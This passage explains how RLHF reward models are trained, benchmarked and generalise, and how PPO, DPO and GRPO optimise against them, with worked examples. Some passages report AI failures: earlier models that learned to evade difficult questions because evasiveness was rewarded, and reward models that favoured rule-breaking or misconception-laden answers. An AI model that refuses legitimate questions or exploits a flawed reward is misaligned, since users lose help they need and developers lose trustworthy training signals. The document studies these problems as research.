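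So the larger model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as a second labeller would have. That is a good result on an unfamiliar kind of text, but not the best possible. Two people who each independently side with the majority 79% of the time will agree with each other only 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21² = 0.67), while a model that always sided with the majority would match each of them 79% of the time. The highest possible accuracy on these news summaries was between 67% and 79%, depending on how labellers' disagreements are spread across the pairs.

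Kirk and colleagues trained a newer reward model, with 7 billion parameters, on the same Reddit comparisons. It predicted 75.8% of labellers' choices on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news. They doubt that the 4.2-point gap means the model is worse at ranking news summaries, because labellers agree less about those summaries, which makes their choices harder for any model to predict. They also used the reward model for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. When it picked from 16 summaries, quality fell no more from Reddit to news than it did for the SFT model's ordinary summaries. If the reward model had also become worse at ranking, the fall should have been larger.

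Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model on finer distinctions. They asked labellers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people did (84.1%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. It was less reliable when an improvement made the summary shorter. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8.

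RLHF produces another kind of unfamiliar text, because the policy's answers change as it trains. On pairs of summaries written by a policy that had already trained on feedback, the reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time. That is modest, but the alternatives were worse. ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, agreed with labellers 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries but only about 50% of the time on these, which is no better than guessing.

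InstructGPT's reward models were only 2.8 percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of labellers whose comparisons they had not been trained on. This figure is an average over five groups of labellers, each held out in turn. OpenAI had selected its labellers with a screening test and given them detailed instructions, so the held-out labellers probably resembled the others much more than the general public would.

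### Sixty-nine harder tests

In the tests so far, either the task stayed the same or the new judges resembled the old ones. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, looked for larger changes that would break a reward model. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training and a different one for testing. In every test item, the reward model had to pick which of two responses followed the instruction better. Their main experiments used LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta.

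Some of the shifts were simply large. After training on Python programming, the reward model picked the right answer to questions about US history 84% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It also did well on a version of Python with altered syntax. These results alone might suggest that it had learned a general idea of following instructions.

The researchers designed other shifts to expose particular mistakes. In a simplified example, the prompt is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, but it also mentions a $100 reward for using them. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often gave the higher score to the response that broke the rule. They also gave higher scores to common human misconceptions, and to right answers when the instruction was explicitly to give a wrong one. Average accuracy over all the test data was 66%.

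An accuracy of 66% is a worse result here than for news summaries, because most of the GENIES pairs have a clear right answer, while labellers disagreed on about a third of the news pairs. A student who checked samples from seven of the GENIES datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels, and models trained directly on the target data usually scored close to 100%. The reward models were therefore capable of distinguishing the responses, but their training had not taught them to use the right criterion.

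To find out what the LLaMA-30B reward model had learned, Clymer and colleagues compared it with a crude rule that always picks the response the base model finds more probable. The two made the same choice in 70% of cases, so the reward model picked the more probable response more often than it picked the one that followed the instruction. Its mistakes overlapped with the rule's only slightly more where the rule had worked well on the training data. This counts against the explanation that the model learned the rule as a shortcut because the better response in the training data was usually also the more probable one. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may more easily pick up traits that are common in web text, such as an agreeable manner, but they have only weak evidence for this.

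Larger models did better on the shifts that were merely large, but on average they did no better on the shifts designed to expose mistakes. High accuracy on familiar data was also a poor guide to generalisation. For the 15 hardest shifts, standard fine-tuning reached 94% when the training and test data came from the same source, compared with 86% for a method that works from patterns in the model's internal activity. The second method generalised better, but still scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15.

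LLaMA-30B is an old model, and the researchers used ChatGPT to write much of the test data, so the exact figures may not carry over to current reward models. The experiment still explains how good results on a new topic can mislead. If the better answer on that topic also looks more ordinary, a model that has learned to prefer ordinary-looking answers will still choose correctly.

### Reward-model benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

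Developers now compare reward models on public benchmarks. RewardBench, from 2024, tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses in chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench pairs a strong response containing a deliberate error with a weaker but more polished one. In November 2026, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* still used both to test reward models.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and for most prompts the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the format. A model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly would rank the good answer above all three wrong ones only 86% of the time if its errors were independent.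 The leading model averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at rejecting off-topic answers but 66.3% at checking whether answers followed exact instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u".

Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers chosen in best-of-n sampling. The score was a much weaker guide to performance in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, and every one that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced a similarly good policy, provided that it suited the training setup. Some top scorers barely helped because they had started from a different model than the policy had. The researchers advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own model rather than use that reward model as it is.

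Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether high scores carry over to other material. *PRMB* (2026) covers counselling conversations that run over several sessions. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to what a particular user wants. Each item has four responses in different styles and a prompt that suits only one of them. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a different response from a request to explain it to teenagers at a community workshop. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70% of pairs, but the top score for choosing correctly with all four responses at once was 49%. AI models wrote the responses and the tailored prompts, and people checked only a fifth of the items, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the test.

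Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. For each pair, they searched for the answers on which the two disagreed most, then asked another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, which reward model was right. The reward model that had led RewardBench 2 came last of the ten.

That model and a closely related one appear in all four tests. Both are 8-billion-parameter models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, but one is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on Alibaba's Qwen3.

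| Test | Llama version | Qwen version |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues: average score, mostly one right answer in four | 84.1% | 78.4% |
| *PRMB*: pairs of counselling responses | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Zhou and Li: pairs of responses in different styles | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Luo and colleagues: pairs on which reward models disagreed most | 24.9% | 37.6% |

The Llama version scores higher on the first test and lower on the other three, so the order on one benchmark is weak evidence of the order on new material. In the last row, the ten models' scores average 50% however good they are, because when two reward models disagree, one must be right and the other wrong. A score of 24.9% means that the model usually lost its sharpest disagreements with the others, according to one AI judge, not that it is wrong about most ordinary answers.

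### Letting an AI do the comparing

A reward model already stands in for human judges once training starts. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic also used an AI to make the comparisons from which the reward model learns. They wanted to train an assistant to avoid harm without collecting any human judgements of harmfulness, so they instead wrote roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution.

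The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which therefore tends to go along with harmful requests. In the first stage, the model answers such a request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. It can repeat this several times with randomly drawn principles. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers, which is ordinary SFT on model-written demonstrations.

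In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model then answers a multiple-choice question about which of the two is better according to a given principle. Its choices replace human comparisons of harmfulness. Bai and colleagues mix these choices with human comparisons of helpfulness, train a reward model on the mixture, and then train the policy against it as in RLHF.

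Before relying on AI judges, the researchers tested them on 438 pairs of answers after choosing the better answer in each pair themselves. Large models did better than small ones, and reasoning step by step before choosing helped further. The best results came close to those of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human judgements.

In the final evaluation, human judges found the models trained with AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human feedback alone. Part of this advantage probably came from a change in how people judged evasive answers. The people who judged harmfulness for Anthropic's earlier models had rewarded evasive answers, so those models learned to avoid difficult questions. For the new evaluation, the researchers told judges to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Human labellers given the new instructions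 might have trained a less evasive model too.

With written principles, a developer can make such a change by editing a sentence and generating new comparisons, whereas changing human labelling would mean collecting the judgements again. A list of ten principles is also short enough for anyone to read, while no one can work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of individual choices. The principles don't need to be detailed. In a follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a reward model based only on what is "best for humanity" discouraged several problematic traits almost as well as one based on principles aimed at those traits.

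AI feedback has since spread well beyond questions of harm. In 2023 Lee and colleagues had an off-the-shelf language model label pairs of summaries and dialogue responses, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results matched those from human labels. They also tried having the language model score answers directly during training, without a separate reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes AI feedback as a major trend and much cheaper than human ranking. *Thomson* (2026) describes using a constitution to generate policies for many contentious issues, with people reviewing a sample of them. The policies serve as marking schemes for a model's answers, and a model loses reward if it refuses to discuss a subject that people may legitimately need help with.

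General-purpose models acting as judges have different strengths from trained reward models. On RewardBench 2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5%, less than the leading reward model, but beat it on mathematics by 89.8% to 77.6%. On Zhou and Li's test, reward models trained to give a score generally did better than language models asked for a verdict. An AI judge can apply a written principle to any prompt, but it still has to work out what the principle requires in each case.

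A reward model can also learn things from an AI's labels that do not carry over to other datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on human preference data, used it to label more pairs, and trained a larger model on those labels. With Qwen3 models and one harmlessness dataset, the larger model beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on new pairs from the same dataset, but by only 0.52 on a different harmlessness dataset. The researchers suspected that training had overwritten broadly useful features of the original model, so they added a penalty for changing its internal representations. This usually improved transfer, in one case raising the gain over the teacher from 0.60 points to 4.41. But one larger model trained with the penalty still did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on a dataset it had not trained on.

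## Training the model against the reward

A developer uses a finished reward model in the same way whether people or another AI made the comparisons behind it.

### One round of training

A round begins with a prompt, such as a customer's request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career, and no human-written answer. The policy generates an answer by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities, so a second attempt would usually differ. The reward model takes the prompt and the finished answer and outputs a score for the answer, say 1.50.

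The next step is to calculate how likely the reference model would have been to write the same answer. Suppose the policy was 148 times as likely to write it. In an answer of 100 tokens, that takes an increase of only about 5% in the probability of each token. The KL penalty is the natural logarithm of this ratio, here 5.0, multiplied by a coefficient β. OpenAI set β at 0.02 for InstructGPT, which would make the penalty 0.10 and leave a reward of 1.40.

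Scores may run higher for some kinds of request than for others, so the algorithm compares the reward of 1.40 with a predicted reward for that prompt. If the prediction was 1.00, the algorithm makes the tokens of this answer a little more probable, and if it was 1.60, a little less probable. Either way, the update changes parameters that the policy uses for every prompt, so training on one customer's question can affect answers on other subjects.

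Ouyang and colleagues processed 512 answers at a time and 256,000 in all, or about eight for each prompt.

### What training tries to maximise

Over many rounds, training tries to make the following average as high as possible:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, r is the reward model's score, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to that answer. The penalty for a single answer is negative, and so adds to the reward, when the policy was less likely to write it than the reference model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is never below zero. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name.

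Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep producing varied answers, and it keeps those answers similar to the ones the reward model was trained on.

The first reason for a KL penalty applies even if the reward model is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without a penalty, the best possible policy gives the single highest-scoring answer every time, because any probability on a second-best answer lowers the average score. They concede that a user may want only the best answer for a task like summarising, but argue that a spread of answers is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is.

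### How PPO makes the update

An answer is a series of separate choices among tokens, so training can't improve it through small, continuous changes. Reinforcement learning instead tries answers and makes the better ones more likely. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced for simulated robots and Atari games.

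PPO gets its predictions from a value function, a second network that estimates at each token how much reward the answer will receive. The difference between the actual reward and the estimate is the advantage. Training makes a token more probable when its advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. OpenAI's value function started as a copy of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues kept theirs completely separate from the policy, because early updates to a shared network could have damaged what the policy had learned in its original training.

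The algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. The current policy writes a batch of answers.
2. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty.
3. The value function's estimates turn the rewards into advantages.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy in several small steps, and adjusts the value function to predict better.
5. It discards the batch, and the updated policy writes a new one.

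The fourth step can go wrong because the policy wrote the answers before the adjustments began, and each adjustment makes them a less reliable guide to what it does now. PPO deals with this by clipping. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability above 0.12 does not improve the training objective any further. If its advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering the probability below 0.08. This 20% limit is adjustable, and OpenAI used 20% for InstructGPT. PPO does not clip when an adjustment has moved a probability in the wrong direction, so later adjustments can correct the mistake.

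Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which random behaviour scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version that clipped at 20% averaged 0.82. The best version that used a penalty instead averaged 0.74, and a version with neither averaged −0.39.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from where it was at the start of the current batch, but over many batches, small moves in the same direction can add up to a large one. The KL penalty is therefore still needed, because it measures the policy's distance from a fixed reference model.

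PPO requires a lot of computing power because the policy, reference model, reward model and value function must all be available at once. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days (a GPU is a chip used for such training) to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summarising model.

### What perfect training would produce

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

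π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the ideal policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Korbak and colleagues compare this to updating a belief, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof that no other policy does as well.

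Suppose there are only three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.912 |

With β at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum, 1.75, gives the figures in the table. The average reward rises from 0.35 under the reference model to 0.81. With β at 0.25, the multipliers for B and C are about 55 and 2,981, and the average reward is 1.91. As in the reward model's training, only the differences between rewards matter.

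An answer with a probability of zero under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, because any multiple of zero is zero. Language models seldom give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but very rare answers have nearly the same problem. A fourth answer, D, with a reward of 3 and a reference probability of one in a million, would have a probability under the ideal policy of about 0.1% with β at 0.25, and about one in 87,000 with β at 1. A real training run would do worse, because the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the policy has written, and with about eight attempts at each prompt the policy would almost certainly never write D.

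RLHF therefore makes some of the answers the model can already produce more likely and others less likely. This agrees with OpenAI's description of InstructGPT's training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. The model can still give new answers, because a long answer can be new as a whole even if each of its steps is fairly probable. Training on one prompt can also make a useful behaviour more common on others, so an answer that was once too rare to appear may turn up often enough for training to reinforce it.

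The same arithmetic limits how thoroughly RLHF can remove bad behaviour. No finite penalty reduces an answer's probability to exactly zero, and answer A still has a probability of 0.4% even when β is 0.25.

The ideal solution is less useful for predicting where a particular run ends. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 followed by 21 zeros. A perfectly trained policy would therefore prefer an answer scoring one point higher even if the reference model were a billion billion times less likely to give it. Training on 256,000 answers could not find answers that rare, so a real policy stops well short of the ideal, and the length of training matters as well as β. Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in how their account separates aiming at the wrong target from failing to reach it. They also admit that it does not yet explain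 some regularities in real runs, such as the average reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### Where human supervision runs out

People supplied less and less for each prompt as InstructGPT's training went on.

| Stage | Training prompts | Share from customers | What people supplied for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 | 11% | a written answer |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | 80% | a ranking of four to nine answers |
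| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | 100% | nothing |

Even the first row overstates how much people wrote. Contractors sometimes wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI made several training items from it by varying which examples it included. Demonstrations for contractor-written prompts averaged only 38 tokens.

In the last stage, human judgement reached the policy only through the reward model, which had learned mostly from comparisons of SFT models' answers.

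Differences in the training prompts complicate the comparison between copying and feedback. Customer prompts made up a small minority of the SFT data but all of the reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI tested the models mainly on prompts from other customers. Some of InstructGPT's advantage over the SFT model could therefore come from practice on more realistic prompts rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Contrary to the usual description, InstructGPT also started from a different SFT model than the one in the published comparisons. Its starting model was trained for two passes through the demonstrations, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in, while the SFT model in the comparisons was trained for 16 passes.

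RLHF takes less human effort than SFT but more computation. Ouyang and colleagues measure the computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of work at a million billion operations a second. For the largest models, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, RLHF took 60, and the original training of GPT-3 took 3,640. SFT needs less computation because it learns from text that already exists, whereas in RLHF the policy has to write every answer first and other models have to assess it. The 60 also includes more training on GPT-3's original training text, which OpenAI mixed in to protect the model's other abilities.

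### Choosing the best of several answers

PPO is one way to get high-scoring answers, and developers have found ways to omit parts of it. Best-of-n sampling omits policy training and gives the user the answer that the reward model scores highest out of n.

In the three-answer example, the reference model gives C 5% of the time. The best of four answers is C 19% of the time, B 57% and A 24%. The best of 16 is C 56% of the time, B 44% and A about 0.3%. Best-of-n also reweights what the model already produces. It can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before, so very rare answers stay rare.

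Best-of-n sampling is simple, and a developer can switch to a better reward model immediately. But it doesn't train the model, so the model has to generate n answers for every user request. PPO requires extra computation during training, but the trained model then generates only one answer per request.

Developers also use the idea to prepare training data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a technical report on a model from the chip company Nvidia, describes generating several versions of a piece of low-level graphics-chip code, checking that they were correct, and keeping the fastest. The model then learned from the selected code by SFT. The correctness check and speed measurement replaced the reward model, and training on the results meant that generating and comparing versions happened once, during data preparation, instead of every time the model was used.

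### Learning directly from comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the sampling of answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it by rearranging the ideal solution to get the reward from the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the table above, with β at 1, the probability of answer C rises from 0.05 to 0.21, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old is 1.44. The probability of answer A falls from 0.70 to 0.40, which gives −0.56. These logarithms differ by 2, as do the two answers' rewards. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's.

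A reward model's training loss needs only such differences. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the logarithms into the loss in place of the reward model's scores:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ] − β log[ π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ] )

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Each update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The push is stronger when the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

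In practice, DPO is much like SFT because it trains on a fixed set of text, but it also learns from the rejected answers. Rafailov and colleagues reported that, in tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did as well or better at summarising and at writing single replies in a dialogue.

DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule, but real datasets cover only a few of the possible answers. The DPO loss depends only on how much the log-probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one, so training can reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody has compared. With PPO, the reward model scores such answers once the policy starts to write them, though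 perhaps inaccurately, whereas standard DPO has no step for scoring the policy's new answers.

### Grading answers against one another

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the sampling and the reward but drops the value function. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The paper explains that the value function is inconvenient because it is usually about as large as the policy and has to make a prediction at every token, even though the reward model normally scores only the finished answer.

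GRPO instead has the policy write a group of answers to the same question and uses the group's average reward as the prediction. It subtracts this average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each token gets an advantage of +1.73 if its answer is right and −0.58 if it is wrong.

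The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO saves memory because it uses two large sets of model weights (the policy and the reference model) instead of three. But the policy has to write many more answers to each prompt (64 in the original experiments). GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, but makes the KL penalty a separate term in the objective instead of subtracting it from each reward.

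If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the group then has no effect on the policy except through the KL penalty. A policy that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one right answer in a group of 16, so it will usually learn nothing from that problem. Very easy problems also teach it little, because every answer tends to be right. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes filtering out prompts that the SFT model answered correctly every time.

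*DeepSeekMath* reports that training with GRPO raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The training questions were related to MATH and one other English-language benchmark, but accuracy on the Chinese benchmark CMATH also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy and continues training. This loosens the KL penalty considerably. If the reward model stayed the same, two ideal rounds with β at 1 would have the same result as one round with β at 0.5. In the three-answer example, C would reach 21% after the first round and 52% after the second.

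### What developers use in 2026

*WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of a modern training recipe, and GRPO as a widely used form of reinforcement learning. DPO is still a standard baseline. *GAW-PO* (2026), for example, tests a new variant against baselines that follow the DPO recipe for OLMo 3, an open model from 2025.

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super with SFT on more than 7 million examples, then with reinforcement learning using GRPO, with 256 prompts per batch and 16 answers per prompt. Most of the reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards on 21 kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and software tool use. Nvidia also trained a reward model on human preferences, used it alongside the verifiable rewards, and ended with a separate RLHF stage.

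That reward model is generative, meaning it is a language model that writes out a judgement instead of producing only a number. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes an earlier model in the same series, cites several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley–Terry ones. Better generalisation would make it harder for a policy to find poor answers that score well.

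Five recent training runs, described in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), have no KL penalty. They compare each answer with its group's average, as GRPO does, but do not divide by the standard deviation. The solution derived above does not apply to these runs, because nothing in their objective pulls the policy back towards its starting point. However, they train only a small set of added parameters, which may limit how much the model changes.

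*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs further from the InstructGPT recipe. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, using SFT and then GRPO. For tasks with no simple way to check an answer, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with the policy itself, which grades answers against written marking schemes. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's grading along with its answers. According to DeepSeek, this needs only a small number of human annotations.

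DeepSeek used on-policy distillation to combine more than ten specialist models into one. The final model writes an answer, a relevant specialist supplies its own probabilities for every token in it, and training moves the final model's probabilities towards the specialist's. The final model still learns by copying the specialist, but it does so on text it wrote itself, including any mistakes.

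## Tests of human-feedback models on new topics, tasks and judges

Kirk and colleagues point out that until 2023, almost all research on RLHF tested models on the same kind of input they had trained on. The main exception was Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, which trained models to imitate Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, then trained some of these models further with RLHF. The dataset contained about 123,000 posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens.

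To score a model, labellers read a post with two summaries, one by the model and one by the user, and chose the better one. They chose the summary from a feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. For a feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 70%. When labellers scored qualities separately, the feedback models also did better on accuracy and coherence, but their biggest advantage was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary included.

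A longer summary can cover more, and the feedback models had learned to write close to the upper length limit. Stiennon and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that predicted labellers' choices from the two summaries' sources and relative lengths, and used it to estimate win rates at equal length. The feedback models' win rates against the users' summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, which left the larger model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of the difference between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and the supervised model of the same size. Part of the advantage from length may be a real improvement, since the limit allowed longer summaries and some readers would want them.

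### From Reddit posts to news articles

The researchers then had the models summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without training them further. Labellers scored each summary from 1 to 7. All the models in this table have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copied Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
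| Base model with examples in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Model trained on feedback about Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| Model that copied news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news sites' own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model scored 0.84 points higher than the model that had only copied Reddit summaries, and almost as high as one trained on news. Stiennon and colleagues also estimated how much each model's scores rose with summary length. An extra 48 characters would add 0.18 points at the copying model's rate and 0.42 at the feedback model's. Length might therefore account for between a fifth and a half of the difference.

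These results suggest that copying Reddit users taught the models little about summarising news, and that labellers' judgements of Reddit summaries were more helpful. The copying model did worse than the base model it had started from, but this is weak evidence that the Reddit demonstrations did harm, because the base model had examples of good news summaries in its prompt. At the smaller size, the copying model did slightly better than the base model.

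The feedback model came close to the news sites' highlights, but these were a low standard. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the highlights by a wide margin. In 20 cases where that preference was especially strong, the researchers found that 13 of the highlights left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The sites had probably written the highlights for people who had already seen the headline. Both Reddit-trained models also read only about the first 512 tokens of each article, so the test partly measured how well they summarised an article's opening.

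The feedback model did not copy whole sentences, the problem that had spoiled OpenAI's 2019 summarisation experiment. About 51% of the word pairs in its news summaries appeared in the same order in the article, compared with 57% for the model that imitated Reddit users and 76% for the base model. Closer supervision of the labellers probably helped. On one set of summaries, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

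### What the same money would have bought

The copying models learned from text that Reddit users had written for their own purposes, while the reward model learned from people OpenAI had hired and trained to judge summaries carefully. The feedback models therefore had better human data as well as a different training method. In a fairer comparison, labellers would have spent as much time writing demonstrations as they spent judging summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford this.

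It is hard to guess how that comparison would have turned out. If writing a summary takes a labeller three times as long as comparing two, the time spent on the 64,832 comparisons would have produced about 22,000 demonstrations, more than OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. Labellers following the project's own instructions would presumably have included more of each post than the Reddit users did, and a model trained on their summaries would have learned to do the same. This would probably have narrowed the gap between 61% and 43%.

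Two years earlier, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues had pointed out that non-experts can often give feedback, whereas demonstrations have to come from experts and might cost much more. They were unsure which method would need more data.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) came closer to a fair comparison, because its labellers both wrote demonstrations and compared answers. Its models, from the GPT-3 family, summarised short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until they had one summary of the whole book. This let labellers judge each step without reading the whole book. Reading it would have made each example more than 50 times as expensive.

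Reinforcement learning scaled better than copying when Wu and colleagues compared them on smaller sections of books. On whole books, the feedback model also did significantly better than the copying model, though its summaries were as good as human-written ones for only about 5% of books. One of the test books was Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*, which came out too late to be in the training data. Two of the eight sentences in the copying model's best-rated summary were about a woman named Laura who had breast cancer. The feedback model's best-rated summary kept to the presidency, including healthcare reform and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

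The project also produced evidence of generalisation within a book. After training on only the opening passages and one summary that combined them, the model could carry out the whole procedure. The later steps were difficult because they used summaries that the model had written itself, and each round of training changed those summaries. More training on passages also generally improved the combined summaries, although Wu and colleagues did not measure the effect systematically. As in the Reddit experiment, reinforcement learning started from a model that had already been trained to copy demonstrations, so the feedback model had learned from more human work in total.

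The advantage of comparisons may depend on the task. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) compared models trained to imitate good answers with models trained to tell better answers from worse ones, at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers measured how accurately each model could identify the better answer. They did not use reinforcement learning to train any of the models to write better answers.

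Learning from comparisons worked much better than imitation on tasks where answers vary in quality, such as summarisation, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. There was little difference on tasks where an answer simply passes or fails, such as coding. Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in line with the model that supplies its reward. If they were right, Stiennon and colleagues chose a task that favours feedback, and their result may not carry over to tasks with one right answer.

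### InstructGPT and other people's requests

InstructGPT was a broader test, because the model had to respond to whatever OpenAI's customers typed. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on requests from customers whose data they had kept out of training. These customers were new, but they used the same service for similar purposes. The table shows how often labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of other models with 175 billion parameters.

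| Other model | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on contractors' demonstrations (SFT) | 73% |

The 85% is the most striking figure but the least relevant here, because plain GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. A good prompt alone reduced the figure to 71%. To find that prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before customers' requests, and the team used the one that got GPT-3 the highest reward model score.

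The 73% against the SFT model is the most useful figure for comparing copying with feedback. The margin is large, but the two models also differed in their training prompts and in the number of training passes over the demonstrations. The figures for FLAN and T0 mostly reflect the difference between academic language tasks and customers' requests.

These percentages do not measure distances on a single scale. The FLAN model won 30% of its comparisons with the SFT model, and InstructGPT won 73% of its comparisons with the same SFT model. If the Bradley–Terry rule held exactly, InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but labellers preferred it only 78% of the time. A model's win rate therefore depends partly on which model it is compared with, and win rates from different studies are even harder to compare.

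Most of the test requests came from OpenAI customers who had written them for earlier instruction-following models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with requests that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were much the same, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

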